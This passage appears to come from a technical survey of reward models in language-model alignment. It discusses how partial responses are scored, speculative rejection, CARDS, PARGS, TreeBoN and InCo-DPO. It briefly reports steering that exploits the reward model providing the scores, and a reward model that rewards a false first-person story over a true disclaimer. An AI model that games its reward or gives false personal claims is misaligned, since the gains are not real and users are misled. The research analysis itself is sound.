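where $y_c$ is the truly better response, $y_r$ the worse one and $\bar V(x)$ the policy's estimated average score for the prompt. If the average is 2 and the reward model gives the better response 1 and the worse one 1.5, ordinary accuracy records an error and this measure doesn't. It usually predicted the gains better, but its correlations also stayed below 0.4.

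They also tried giving more weight to pairs that the policy was likely to write, much as WPO does in training, but this didn't help consistently. Including accuracy on improbable responses therefore doesn't seem to be the main reason the measure predicts badly. This is some evidence that a mismatch between the test responses and the policy's own doesn't explain everything.

Generative judges show a similar gap. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to judge creative writing. "Thinking" judges reasoned before choosing the better of two stories, while "answer-only" judges gave only their choice. Each judge then labelled new pairs of stories from a policy being trained with DPO. A 32B answer-only judge trained on Reddit votes labelled the smaller judges' training data and rated the resulting policies.

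Thinking judges were more accurate than answer-only judges on a fixed set of human-written stories at every size. But answer-only judges produced the better policy at peak performance in 7 of 8 matched settings, by an average of 126 Elo points, which means winning about 67% of comparisons on the usual Elo scale. Policies trained by thinking judges also declined more after their peak, losing 130 points by the end of training, compared with 60 for policies trained by answer-only judges.

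Checkpoints of a single judge showed the same kind of reversal. A 4B thinking judge's accuracy rose from 59.7% to 82.3% during training, but an earlier checkpoint with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than the final one. Both checkpoints had the same base and format, so these can't explain the difference.

Larger differences in accuracy did matter. The policy peaked at 961 points with a trained 4B answer-only judge, but at only 476 with the off-the-shelf version. In the PPO runs with flipped labels, the worst reward model lowered the policy's score to 38.0. A benchmark can therefore rule out bad reward models, but it's much less useful for choosing among good ones.

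The advantage of answer-only judges may come partly from the evaluator, which is itself an answer-only Qwen3 model. Raychev and colleagues had a different and larger Qwen3 model compare stories from two of the settings, and it chose the answer-only policy's story in 42 of 80 cases, which they call inconclusive. The Elo gaps in those two settings, 135 and 269 points, correspond to about 60 wins out of 80, so the advantage seems smaller under the second judge. In one of the settings, 94% of the stories by the policy trained with the answer-only judge opened with the same line.

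## What the score of an unfinished response means

Reward models learn from complete responses, but developers sometimes use them to score unfinished ones. They may want to stop unpromising samples early, steer a language model while it writes, or let one model finish what another has started. The score of the text so far, called a prefix, could measure how good the response would be if it stopped there or how good the finished response is likely to be. These can differ a lot, and the score alone doesn't show which one it measures.

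### The value of a prefix

For most of these uses, the likely quality of the finished response matters more. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, express it as a value function, a standard idea from reinforcement learning. The value of a prefix $y_{\leq t}$, the first $t$ tokens of a response to prompt $x$, is

$$V^{\pi}(x, y_{\leq t}) = \mathbb{E}_{y_{>t} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x,\, y_{\leq t})}\left[ r(x, y) \right]$$

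To estimate it, let policy $\pi$ finish the prefix many times, score each finished response and take the average. Because $\pi$ is part of the formula, a prefix has no value until one says who will continue it. Suppose one opening sets up an elegant but difficult proof and another sets up a routine calculation:

| Prefix | Value if a stronger policy finishes | Value if a weaker policy finishes |
|---|---|---|
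| Difficult proof | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Routine calculation | 0.6 | 0.5 |

A scalar reward model takes only the prompt and the prefix as input, so it gives the difficult proof the same score regardless of which policy will finish it. A score of 0.8 is wrong for the weaker policy, 0.3 is wrong for the stronger one, and 0.55 is wrong for both. Using only the ranking doesn't help, because which opening is better depends on the policy.

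The value of an unfinished response also depends on how many tokens it has left. In *TreeBoN*, Qiu, Lu and colleagues (2024) found that best-of-128 sampling solved 44% of GSM8K problems with a limit of 192 tokens and 97% with a limit of 384. A careful, wordy opening is worth much less under the tighter limit.

A true value function has a property that makes it possible to check whether a reward model's partial scores behave like values:

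$$V^{\pi}(x, y_{\leq t}) = \sum_{v} \pi(v \mid x, y_{\leq t})\; V^{\pi}(x, y_{\leq t}\, v)$$

where $v$ runs over the possible next tokens. The value now is the average of the values one token later, weighted by how likely the policy is to write each token. If the policy is almost certain to write a particular sentence next, writing it should barely change the value. And averaged over the policy's own continuations, the value should neither rise nor fall as the response gets longer.

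### Why training leaves partial scores open

*A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a reward model trained only on full responses may assign any score to partial ones. The Bradley-Terry loss compares one full response with another, so it contains no scores for partial responses.

Their proof divides a response's score into one reward per token, so that a prefix's score is the sum of its tokens' rewards. Training determines only the total. For a four-token response with a score of 2, all of these are possible:

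| Rewards for the four tokens | Score after each token |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 2 | 0, 0, 0, 2 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 |
| 5, −9, 3, 3 | 5, −4, −1, 2 |

The loss is the same for all of these rows. The top row is an extreme case from the paper, in which a language model steered by the partial scores would get no guidance until the last token.

The theorem is about what the loss determines, which can differ from what a trained network does. Scores for partial responses aren't guaranteed to be right, but it would be surprising if they were random. A reward model processes partial and complete responses with the same weights, and its training data include short complete responses that can look much like the openings of longer ones.

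Results from Rashid and colleagues' own experiments suggest that a reward model's scores for unfinished responses aren't arbitrary. One of their baselines was ARGS, Khanov and colleagues' method, which uses a full-response reward model to score each candidate next token. On summaries of Reddit posts, ARGS raised the average reward of GPT-2 large, a model from 2019, from −0.11 to 1.57, as measured by a separate reward model. Arbitrary scores would be very unlikely to produce that gain. In a translation test, ARGS scored 29.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, compared with 31.7 for ordinary greedy decoding. The reported uncertainty was more than 3 points, so this difference doesn't establish whether ARGS made the translations worse.

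Rashid and colleagues also compared partial scores with human judgement. They took 40 pairs of human-written summaries, cut them to different lengths, and asked two people which summary in each pair looked more promising. After they removed ties, a full-response reward model matched the people's choices on 50% of pairs cut to a quarter of their length, 43% at half, 50% at three quarters and 80% at full length. With at most ten pairs per length, the difference between 50% and 80% is about three pairs. People may also struggle to compare unfinished summaries, which would lower the agreement for any reward model.

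### Partial scores as a filter

Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, rely on partial scores to make best-of-N cheaper. Their method starts many more responses than one GPU could finish:

1. The language model extends all the responses until the GPU is nearly out of memory.
2. The reward model scores each one as it stands. If a response has already ended, this is its final score.
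3. The method drops a fixed share of the responses, those with the lowest scores, and continues the rest.
4. It repeats these steps until every remaining response has ended, then returns the one with the highest score.

One example is a request for help with hacking a bank account. Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote 1,000 responses, and a reward model built on Mistral 7B scored them after 256 tokens and again when they were complete. A response that refused scored 2.92 at first and 8.19 at the end. One that began to explain how hackers work scored −1.88 and then −0.50. If the method had dropped every response that scored below 2.92 after 256 tokens, it would have kept the one with the highest final score and saved about 85% of the tokens. The method drops a fixed share of responses instead, because nobody knows the right cutoff in advance.

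The table shows length-controlled win rates against best-of-120, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge and ArmoRM as the reward model. All these models date from 2024 or earlier.

| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-480 | 61.8 | 59.9 | 53.1 |
| Best-of-3,840 | 77.2 | 57.9 | 54.0 |
| Speculative rejection, dropping half each time | 73.3 | 77.9 | 58.8 |

Partial scores were at least good enough that early rejection did little harm. The 20-point lead for Llama 3 8B is harder to explain. Starting more responses is unlikely to be the whole reason, because increasing the number of samples from 480 to 3,840 didn't help ordinary best-of-N. The two methods also used different generation code, which may have contributed.

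A filter can work with quite inaccurate scores. Suppose partial and final scores are normally distributed and one cut removes the lower half of 1,000 responses. The best response will usually end up about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, so even a weak correlation tends to put it in the upper half early on:

| Correlation between partial and final scores | Chance that the best response survives |
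|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 63% |
| 0.3 | 84% |
| 0.5 | 97% |

Success at filtering therefore doesn't show that partial scores are accurate enough for a more demanding job, such as choosing between two decent openings.

### Reading the correlations

A correlation between partial and final scores can be misleading when it pools responses to different prompts. Some prompts get high scores throughout and others get low ones, and the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't control those differences. Suppose they account for three quarters of the variance in both partial and final scores, and the scores are otherwise unrelated. The pooled correlation is then 0.75, even though the partial scores are useless for choosing between responses to the same prompt.

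Sun and colleagues avoid this by calculating the correlation between partial and final scores separately for each of 100 AlpacaFarm prompts. They report positive correlations, though they expect the strength to vary between prompts.

Responses that end before the cutoff can also inflate the correlation, because their partial and final scores are identical. If 30% of responses end early and the partial and final scores of the rest are uncorrelated, the overall correlation is still about 0.3, assuming that both groups have similar averages and spreads. This could affect Sun and colleagues' results, since they note that Llama 3 8B Instruct tends to write short responses.

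The same caution applies to *InCo-DPO*, which reports a correlation of 0.81 between the score of the first 100 tokens and the score of the full response. Responses shorter than 100 tokens are compared with themselves, which raises the figure. If the calculation also pools responses to different prompts, the correlation within a typical prompt could be well below 0.81. The relevant correlation for choosing an opening is the one within a prompt, among responses longer than 100 tokens.

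### Scores that jump between sentences

Qiu and colleagues doubt that partial scores are reliable. They used a reward model built on Llama 3 to track how the score of a response by Llama 3 8B changed as the response grew. In one example, the response explains how to estimate a variance. The running scores below are the sums of the changes they report.

| Latest text | Change | Running score |
|---|---|---|
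| What high and low variance mean | +0.32 | 6.23 |
| "you can use the following formula:" | −6.13 | 0.10 |
| The formula | +0.56 | 0.66 |
| Start of the explanation of its symbols | +4.12 | 4.78 |
| Two more symbols explained | −3.64 | 1.14 |
| Remaining explanation and start of an example | +4.60 | 5.74 |
| "The sum of the squared differences" | +4.47 | 10.21 |

These scores don't behave like values. After the words "the following formula:", a formula will almost certainly follow, so a forecast should not drop by 6 points and then recover. The drop would make more sense as a judgement of the text as a finished response, since an answer that ends with those words is a bad one. But that doesn't explain all the scores. The last row stops in the middle of a sentence and has the highest score of all, and in another example, a line containing only the word "Example:" raised the score by 3.05.

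Selection may explain the high final scores, since both examples won best-of-N and so had the highest final scores among the samples. If scores depend on where the text stops, best-of-N will favour responses that happened to stop when their score was high. The other example also ends mid-sentence, with a rise of 3.71. The earlier jumps are probably more representative in size.

Qiu and colleagues also compared the score at a third of the response's length with the final score for a single AlpacaFarm prompt, this time using a reward model built on Llama 7B. They found "barely any correlation" and concluded that the assumption behind speculative rejection doesn't hold. One prompt is too little evidence for that conclusion, especially as the reward model was different and the prefixes were at most 64 tokens long, compared with 256 in the hacking example.

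A weak correlation between a prefix's score and the final score doesn't necessarily mean the reward model is bad, because the prefix may not determine how the response turns out. If the prefix accounts for a share $s$ of the variance in final scores, even a perfect value function can't achieve a correlation above $\sqrt{s}$. For example, if the first third of a response accounts for a quarter of the variance, the limit is 0.5. To tell whether the reward model is at fault, one would have to complete the same prefix many times and compare the reward model's score for the prefix with the average final score.

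### Cutting where a thought ends

Li and colleagues propose that partial scores are reliable if the text stops at a sensible place. Their method, Cascade Reward Sampling (CARDS), builds a response one segment at a time. A segment ends when the language model becomes unsure what to write next, which they measure by the entropy of the next token:

$$\mathcal{H}(t) = -\sum_{v} \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

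The method ends a segment when the entropy of the next-token distribution reaches about 3. With natural logarithms, that is as uncertain as a choice between about 20 equally likely tokens. The idea is that a language model is usually more confident in the middle of a phrase than at the start of a new one. The reward model scores the response so far, including the new segment. The method then keeps the segment or samples another, and is more likely to keep it if the score is high for that point in the response.

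Using Llama 7B and HH-RLHF, a dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless responses, Li and colleagues found that scores at these points correlated better with final scores than scores at fixed lengths did, and distinguished chosen from rejected responses more accurately. The correlation was stronger for longer prefixes. HH-RLHF has only two responses per prompt, so these correlations presumably pool responses across prompts and could overstate how well the scores separate responses to the same prompt.

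From this, Li and colleagues conclude that a reward model's score at such a point approximates the value of the prefix under the base model. If the scores were values under the policy that writes the response, they would stay level on average as the response grows. But Li and colleagues observe that longer prefixes tend to score higher, and CARDS raises its acceptance threshold with length to allow for this, which counts against taking their conclusion literally. A reward model might still rank prefixes of similar length correctly even if it gets their values wrong, and that would be enough for many purposes.

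Cutting a response where entropy is high may leave text that ends with a finished thought, which makes it more like the complete responses the reward model was trained on. But high entropy also means that what comes next is unusually uncertain, so the rest of the response may be no easier to predict even if the text so far is easier to judge.

The simpler rule of cutting at every full stop worked at least as well as the entropy rule. In a test with Mistral 7B, GPT-4 gave responses built this way an average score of 7.80 out of 10, compared with 7.66 for the entropy rule, though building them took about 55% more calls to the language model. These scores support the idea that complete units of text are easier to score, but they don't show that entropy is the best way to find those units.

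Comparisons between CARDS and TreeBoN, which branches and prunes partial responses, don't settle which is better, because each method does better in its own paper. In the TreeBoN paper, Qiu and colleagues report that, with a limit of 192 tokens, GPT-4 preferred TreeBoN's responses to ordinary best-of-N's 63% of the time and preferred CARDS's responses to best-of-N's 51% of the time. In the CARDS paper, Li and colleagues report average GPT-4 scores of 6.28 for CARDS and 6.05 for TreeBoN with Llama 7B, and 7.65 and 7.58 with Mistral 7B.

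CARDS also shows how steering by partial scores can exploit the reward model that provides them. With Mistral 7B, CARDS raised the average score on the reward model used for steering from 5.05 to 12.49. The average on a second reward model, built on Llama 7B, rose only from 6.05 to 6.14. The two scales differ, and Li and colleagues caution that the reward models have slightly different preferences. GPT-4's average rating also rose, from 7.05 to 7.65, so some of the gain was real, but most of the increase on the first reward model seems to be specific to it.

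### Training a reward model on prefixes

If the trouble is that reward models never see partial responses, one could show them some. Rashid and colleagues cut both responses in a preference pair to the same length $i$ and apply the Bradley-Terry loss to what remains:

$$\mathcal{L}^{i} = -\log \sigma\left( r(x, y_c^{1:i}) - r(x, y_r^{1:i}) \right)$$

The prefix of the chosen response is labeled as chosen. Many of these labels will be wrong because a response can start badly and still win, but the errors average out over enough data. If responses that begin with prefix A beat responses that begin with prefix B 70% of the time, the loss pushes A's score about 0.85 above B's.

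The score of an unfinished response is a kind of forecast. Rashid and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough reward model, the gap between two prefixes' scores gives the probability that one will lead to a better full response than the other. That probability depends on how the writers in the preference dataset continued their prefixes, but the policy finishing the response may continue them quite differently.

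The proof also assumes that a single score per prefix can reproduce all these probabilities, which isn't generally true. Suppose prefix A always leads to a reward of 0, prefix B leads to 5 or −5 with equal probability, and prefix C always leads to 1. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, B's responses beat A's half the time, so A and B need the same score. C's responses beat A's 73% of the time, so with equal scores for A and B, they should also beat B's 73% of the time. They actually beat B's only 51% of the time, because B's reward varies and a single score can't capture that variation.

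The paper's method, PARGS, generates text by taking the ten most likely next tokens and adding a multiple of each token's partial score to its log probability. The language model doesn't change. The table gives the average reward of 100 responses, again measured by a separate full-response reward model. The policies are GPT-2 large, Llama 2 7B and Zephyr 7B, all from 2023 or earlier.

| Method | Reddit summaries | HH-RLHF dialogue | UltraFeedback |
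|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
| ARGS, full-response reward model | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
| PARGS, partial-response reward model | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
| Best-of-10 | 2.20 | 0.17 | 1.15 |

Training on prefixes clearly helped on summaries, where GPT-4 preferred PARGS's response to ARGS's 73% of the time. On dialogue, the difference could easily be chance. Both methods use scores of partial responses to steer generation, and on dialogue and UltraFeedback they did much worse than best-of-10, which scores only complete responses.

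The amount of partial data mattered. On summaries, PARGS averaged only 1.64, about the same as ARGS, when there were as many training prefixes as full responses. With one and a half times as many prefixes, it averaged 2.32, and adding more made little difference.

Controlled decoding, a method by Mudgal and colleagues, estimates the value directly. It samples many continuations from the base model, scores the finished responses, and trains a model to predict those scores from the prefix. Rashid and colleagues object that this requires new samples and new training for every base model, whereas their reward model works with any. But the value changes with the policy, so a scorer that is never retrained must miss part of what it is supposed to predict. Controlled decoding still did worse than PARGS in their tests, averaging 0.32 on summaries, so having the right target evidently isn't enough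 if the trained predictor is poor.

### What DPO implies about prefixes

A policy trained with DPO provides another source of partial scores. Its implicit reward is a log ratio that one can add up token by token, so it exists for every prefix. For an ideal DPO policy $\pi^*$, summing over all the ways to finish a prefix gives

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_{\leq t} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\leq t} \mid x)} = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y_{>t} \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[ e^{r(x,y)/\beta} \right] - \beta \log Z(x)$$

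The last term is the same for every response prefix for a given prompt. The other term on the right is like the value under the reference model, except that the exponential gives good continuations much more weight. For example, suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the reference model's completions of a risky prefix earn a reward of 1 in 10% of cases and 0 otherwise. The prefix's ordinary value is 0.1, but this term is 0.77. For a safe prefix whose completions always earn 0.5, both are 0.5.

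The risky prefix scores higher because it is the better opening for the ideal trained policy, which would give it a good ending more than 99.9% of the time. The safe prefix is better for the reference model. The sums over continuations can't be calculated exactly for real text, because the number of continuations grows exponentially with length, and a real DPO policy only approximates them.

Qiu and colleagues used a DPO policy's log ratios to prune their tree, giving earlier tokens more weight. They compared this with pruning by an ordinary reward model and with using the same log ratios to choose among complete responses. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each method's responses to those from ordinary best-of-128, with standard errors of about 3 points.

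| Method | 192 tokens | 384 tokens | 576 tokens | 768 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, ordinary reward model | 50.5 | 51.7 | 51.3 | 53.0 |
| Tree, weighted log ratios | 63.6 | 62.2 | 58.2 | 51.3 |
| No tree, weighted log ratios | 58.5 | 52.2 | 57.5 | 53.2 |
| No tree, unweighted log ratios | 64.9 | 51.3 | 43.1 | 39.3 |

Qiu and colleagues take the difference between the top two rows as evidence that ordinary reward models can't score partial responses, but some of that difference has another cause. At 192 tokens, choosing among complete responses with unweighted log ratios did as well as the tree, so most of the gain there seems to come from using a different measure of quality. The tree's 10-point lead at 384 tokens is better evidence that the log ratios work on prefixes, but it has no lead at the two longer limits. Qiu and colleagues add that the log ratios can only compare prefixes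 of equal length.

### When a complete answer goes on

A prefix can also be a complete answer. When asked for the capital of Australia, a policy might write "Canberra" and stop, and receive a reward of 1. Another policy might write the same word but, 40% of the time, add a false claim that lowers the reward to 0.2. The word "Canberra" has a value of 1 for the policy that stops and 0.68 for the one that may continue. A reward model can distinguish a finished answer from an unfinished one only if its input includes the end-of-response token, and even then the input doesn't show how an unfinished answer will continue.

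If scores tend to rise with length, a longer response may score higher even when the extra text adds nothing useful. Li and colleagues found that the highest scores on the HH-RLHF test set went to longer responses. In one example, a user asks whether to lease or buy a car. A 24-word answer, to lease if flexibility matters more than cost and otherwise to buy, scores 4.5. A 70-word answer that repeats "you might want to" four times scores 7.9. The longer answer does mention more considerations, so the extra words aren't all padding. None of these experiments separates length from content. One way to do so would be to add an empty sentence, a correct one or a wrong one to the same finished answer and compare the scores.

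Length also affects comparisons between finished and unfinished responses. Speculative rejection ranks both kinds together, so a short finished answer with a score of 5 can help eliminate an unfinished one that has reached 4 and would have ended at 7. CARDS's rising threshold can allow for this, but it rises toward the same target score for every prompt, even though final scores vary between prompts.

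Many of the "full" responses in these experiments were probably cut off too, like the one that stopped at "The sum of the squared differences". Li and colleagues' best-of-20 baseline used 2,560 calls to the language model per prompt, or 128 tokens per response, and Qiu and colleagues often stopped at 192 tokens. When a "full" response is cut off, the correlation is between the scores of a shorter and a longer partial response. The CARDS paper instructs its GPT-4 and Claude 3 judges not to penalise an answer for being cut off, but nobody can give a scalar reward model that instruction. A developer who caps response length during training or best-of-N faces the same problem, because some of the final scores will depend on where the cap falls.

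## Responses that a stronger model begins and the policy finishes

In InCo-DPO, a stronger model generates the first few tokens of each response, and the policy generates the rest. Wang and colleagues designed the method to get higher rewards from text that is still generated almost entirely by the policy. The stronger model's opening may help little, however, if a weaker policy has to finish the response.

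Replacing the policy's responses with a stronger model's usually raises the reward and lowers the consistency weight, so it's hard to tell which change affected training. Responses that a stronger model begins and the policy finishes can partly separate the two effects, because they can have both a high reward and a high weight.

### How InCo-DPO builds a pair

In the main experiments, the stronger model is Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and the policy is the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B or Llama 3 8B. All three date from 2024. For each UltraFeedback prompt, the process is:

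1. Qwen writes the first 2, 4 or 8 tokens of a response. The length is fixed for each combination of policy and training loss.
2. The policy continues from there until it ends the response. It samples at a temperature of 0.6, compared with 0.8 for the purely on-policy responses.
3. ArmoRM scores five responses made this way, and the best and worst form a DPO pair as usual.

Wang and colleagues expected that having a stronger model begin the response would raise rewards, because partial and final scores had a correlation of 0.81. That correlation comes from responses that Llama 3 both began and finished, so it is weak evidence about responses that one model begins and another finishes. The scores of the continued responses are a more direct test.

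What the policy can learn from the prefix depends on whether the five responses share it, which Wang and colleagues don't specify. Suppose both responses in a pair begin with the same prefix $p$, followed by $a$ in the chosen response and $b$ in the rejected one. The prefix contributes equally to both log ratios, so it cancels, and the quantity inside DPO's sigmoid becomes

$$h = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid x, p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x, p)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(b \mid x, p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b \mid x, p)}$$

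The policy then learns to continue from Qwen's opening, but the loss does not directly train it to write that opening. If the two responses have different openings, the update also favours the chosen response's opening over the rejected one's.

### Rewards, weights and benchmark scores

The table gives results with ordinary DPO. GPT-4 Turbo judged both benchmarks, and the AlpacaEval 2 scores are length-controlled.

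| Policy and training responses | Average reward | Consistency weight | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, before training | – | – | 47.9 | 41.1 |
| Qwen's responses | 0.151 | 0.54 | 65.8 | 54.6 |
| Gemma's own responses | 0.147 | 0.91 | 68.4 | 56.8 |
| Begun by Qwen, finished by Gemma | 0.150 | 0.90 | 71.9 | 60.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, before training | – | – | 22.6 | 21.2 |
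| Qwen's responses | 0.151 | 0.60 | 46.9 | 35.1 |
| Llama's own responses | 0.144 | 1.01 | 48.1 | 35.2 |
| Begun by Qwen, finished by Llama | 0.146 | 0.89 | 50.6 | 37.9 |

A reward gain of 0.003 is larger than it looks, because ArmoRM's scores lie close together. In the Gemma runs, the best and worst of five continued responses differ by about 0.015 on average. If the scores for a prompt are roughly normally distributed, that gap is about 2.3 standard deviations, so the 0.003 gain from Qwen's opening is a little under half a standard deviation.

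For Gemma, the continued responses nearly separate the effects of reward and weight. Training on them scores 3.5 points higher on AlpacaEval 2 than training on Gemma's own responses, which have nearly the same weight but a lower reward. It also scores 6.1 points higher than training on Qwen's responses, which have nearly the same reward but a much lower weight. Wang and colleagues conclude that quality and closeness to the policy both matter. The Llama comparison separates the two factors less well, because the continued responses recover only about a third of the difference in reward and lose more of the weight.

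The advantage also appeared with other prompts and other stronger models. These are AlpacaEval 2 scores for Gemma 2 9B:

| Prompts | Stronger model | Stronger model's responses | Gemma's own | Continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinity-Preference | Qwen2.5-72B | 67.4 | 67.7 | 72.7 |
| HelpSteer2 | Qwen2.5-72B | 53.0 | 56.7 | 64.0 |
| UltraFeedback | Athene-70B | 57.2 | 68.4 | 70.1 |
| UltraFeedback | Llama 3.3 70B | 65.9 | 68.4 | 70.4 |

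The much smaller Gemma 2 2B scored 56.1 with continued responses and between 50 and 51 with either alternative. The method can also require fewer samples, since two continued responses per prompt did about as well as five on-policy ones. However, the UltraFeedback comparisons all use the same on-policy run, which scored 68.4. If that score was low by chance, every stronger model's opening would look better than it is.

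One policy, Mistral-Base, did much better on AlpacaEval 2 after training on off-policy responses from Qwen than after training on its own. Mistral-Base is a version of Mistral 7B whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues suggest that distribution shift does less harm to a policy with so little post-training, which leaves reward as the main influence. They don't report consistency weights for Mistral-Base, so this remains a guess. The result matches the earlier one for Zephyr, but Mistral-Base comes from the Zephyr project, so the two results are hardly independent. Training Mistral-Base on continued responses as well would have helped test the explanation. If distribution shift doesn't matter for this policy, Qwen's full responses should beat the continued ones.

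Wang and colleagues also tried always using a Qwen response as the chosen one and the policy's own as the rejected one, dropping pairs in which the policy's response had the higher reward. Training on these pairs did worse than training on the policy's responses alone. They attribute this to noise from rejecting on-policy responses that were better, but their filter should have removed those pairs. More likely, the policy learned to tell the two sources apart, as it seems to have done in the safety experiments in *More is Less*. With continued responses, the stronger model begins both responses in a pair and the policy finishes them, so the source can't determine which one is chosen.

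### What a few tokens can change

Most of the gain in reward comes from the first 10 tokens of the prefix. Longer prefixes add little, and beyond 50 tokens the average reward falls. Yet Qwen's complete responses have the highest reward, so the reward must rise again at some longer length. The dip fits the idea that a prefix's value depends on which model continues it. After a few tokens, Gemma can still take its own approach to the answer, but after 100 it may have to continue an approach that it would have been unlikely to take and can't carry out as well as Qwen.

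The consistency weight falls steadily as the prefix gets longer. Benchmark scores were best with prefixes of 2, 4, 8 and 10 tokens, although Wang and colleagues had to smooth the curve to show the trend.

An example from the paper shows how so few tokens can have a large effect. The prompt asks the model to describe a time it had a positive impact on someone's life. On its own, Gemma answers that it is a language model without personal experiences, and ArmoRM scores this response 0.0815. Qwen's response begins "A few years ago" and describes tutoring a girl called Maria. When Gemma continues from those four words, it describes tutoring a girl called Sarah, and ArmoRM scores the story 0.2295.

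Gemma wrote both responses, so the difference in reward reflects the decision to answer more than writing ability. Whether the story is better depends on what the user wanted. It would suit someone who needs a sample answer for a job interview, but it is false as a statement about Gemma, while the low-scoring response is true.

Changes like this could account for a lot of the average gain. The increase in this example is 0.148, about 50 times the average gain for Gemma. If one prompt in 50 had an increase this large and the other 49 had none, the average reward would rise by about 0.003. Nobody has reported how many of the continued responses replace a refusal or a disclaimer. It would be easy to count them and recalculate the gain without them.

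In the paper's other example, Gemma is asked what an ion trap looks like. On its own, it opens with a comment that this is tough to describe without a picture, then describes it. When the response starts with the prefix "An ion trap is", Gemma goes straight to a definition, and the reward rises from 0.132 to 0.154. Gemma already answered the question without the prefix, so the higher reward probably reflects a more direct style.

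A different opening can also make a model more accurate. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reports that a first word such as "Okay" or "To" switched reasoning models between checking their work at length and reasoning straight through to an answer. On one kind of arithmetic problem, forcing the longer style raised performance by up to 60%. Some of the reward that Gemma gains from Qwen's openings could therefore reflect real improvements, but ArmoRM's average doesn't show how much.

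### Temperature and rewriting

Wang and colleagues lowered the sampling temperature to make up for the unfamiliar prefix, because a policy picks its most likely tokens more often at a lower temperature. They tested four temperatures with Gemma and a four-token prefix. The margin is the average difference in reward between the chosen and rejected responses.

| Temperature | AlpacaEval 2 | Margin | Consistency weight |
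|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70.9 | 0.0148 | 0.91 |
| 0.6 | 71.9 | 0.0153 | 0.90 |
| 0.7 | 72.4 | 0.0157 | 0.88 |
| 0.8 | 70.6 | 0.0162 | 0.86 |

These runs change the weight while the average reward stays near 0.150, so they isolate the effect of closeness better than the main comparison does. Raising the weight from 0.86 to 0.91 barely changed the benchmark score. Wang and colleagues think two effects offset each other, because a low temperature also makes the five responses more alike, which gives DPO less contrast to learn from. But the four scores are within 2 points of each other, so chance could explain the pattern.

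The table also shows that the weight of 0.90 in the main results is partly due to the lower temperature. At 0.8, the temperature of the on-policy responses, the continued responses have a weight of 0.86, compared with 0.91 for Gemma's own responses. If Qwen's first four tokens were only as unusual for Gemma as the rest of Qwen's writing, they would lower the weight of a 300-token response by less than 0.01. So either the openings are especially unusual for Gemma, or Gemma's writing is less predictable after an opening that it wouldn't have produced itself.

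Another way to combine the two models is to give Gemma the question and Qwen's complete response and have it write an improved version. The rewritten responses have an average reward of 0.151, as high as Qwen's, but a consistency weight of only 0.68. The weight is low even though Gemma wrote every token, because it measures how likely Gemma would be to write the text given the question alone, without Qwen's response.

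| Training responses and loss | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Continued, DPO | 71.9 | 60.8 |
| Rewritten, DPO | 68.4 | 56.9 |
| Continued, WPO | 73.1 | 63.7 |
| Rewritten, WPO | 75.7 | 61.0 |

Rewritten responses did no better than Gemma's own under DPO. They produced the highest AlpacaEval 2 score in the paper under WPO, which gives less weight to responses that the policy is unlikely to write. Wang and colleagues infer that low consistency had made the rewritten responses less effective. If so, WPO must help by giving some pairs more weight than others. Shrinking every pair's loss by the same factor would change little, because their optimiser, AdamW, rescales its updates.

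Continuation still leads on Arena-Hard under WPO, and continuation and rewriting have almost the same average over both benchmarks. But continuation is easier to transfer to a new policy. The rewriting prompt that worked for Gemma didn't work for Llama 3, and Llama 3's rewritten responses could score lower than its unaided ones.

### Other explanations for InCo-DPO's advantage

The continued responses had some advantages unrelated to Qwen's openings, including a lower temperature. At a temperature of 0.8, the AlpacaEval 2 score is 70.6, so the lead over Gemma's own responses shrinks from 3.5 points to 2.2.

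Wang and colleagues also searched for good settings for InCo-DPO, but for on-policy training they used the settings that Meng and colleagues had recommended. The search covered four learning rates and three prefix lengths, which makes 12 combinations if they tried them all. If all 12 were equally good and each score had a random error of 1 point, the best would still look about 1.6 points better than the average. The learning rate they picked for Gemma with DPO was also the highest of the four. A fair comparison would use the same temperature and the same search for the policy's own responses.

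The results with SimPO suggest that this matters. Meng and colleagues developed SimPO, so their recommended settings are probably good. On AlpacaEval 2, continued responses scored 0.9 points higher than on-policy ones for Gemma (72.3 against 71.4) and 0.2 points higher for Llama (51.0 against 50.8). On Arena-Hard, they scored 3.3 points higher for Gemma and 0.6 points higher for Llama. Continued responses never did worse, but most of these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

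Some of the Llama 3 runs appear to have gone wrong. After WPO training on a hybrid pool of four on-policy responses and one from Qwen, Llama scored 36.1 on AlpacaEval 2, 12 points below ordinary DPO on its own responses. Zhou and colleagues had found that WPO worked well for Llama 3 with a hybrid pool, though their stronger model was GPT-4-turbo. Continued responses, with a weight of 0.91, reached only 37.4 with WPO. Since both kinds of data scored poorly, the cause is probably the WPO training rather than the mixing of sources. Wang and colleagues suspect that WPO makes Llama 3 forget what it had learned. The problem did not appear with Gemma, where continued responses beat the hybrid pool by 0.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 3.9 on Arena-Hard.

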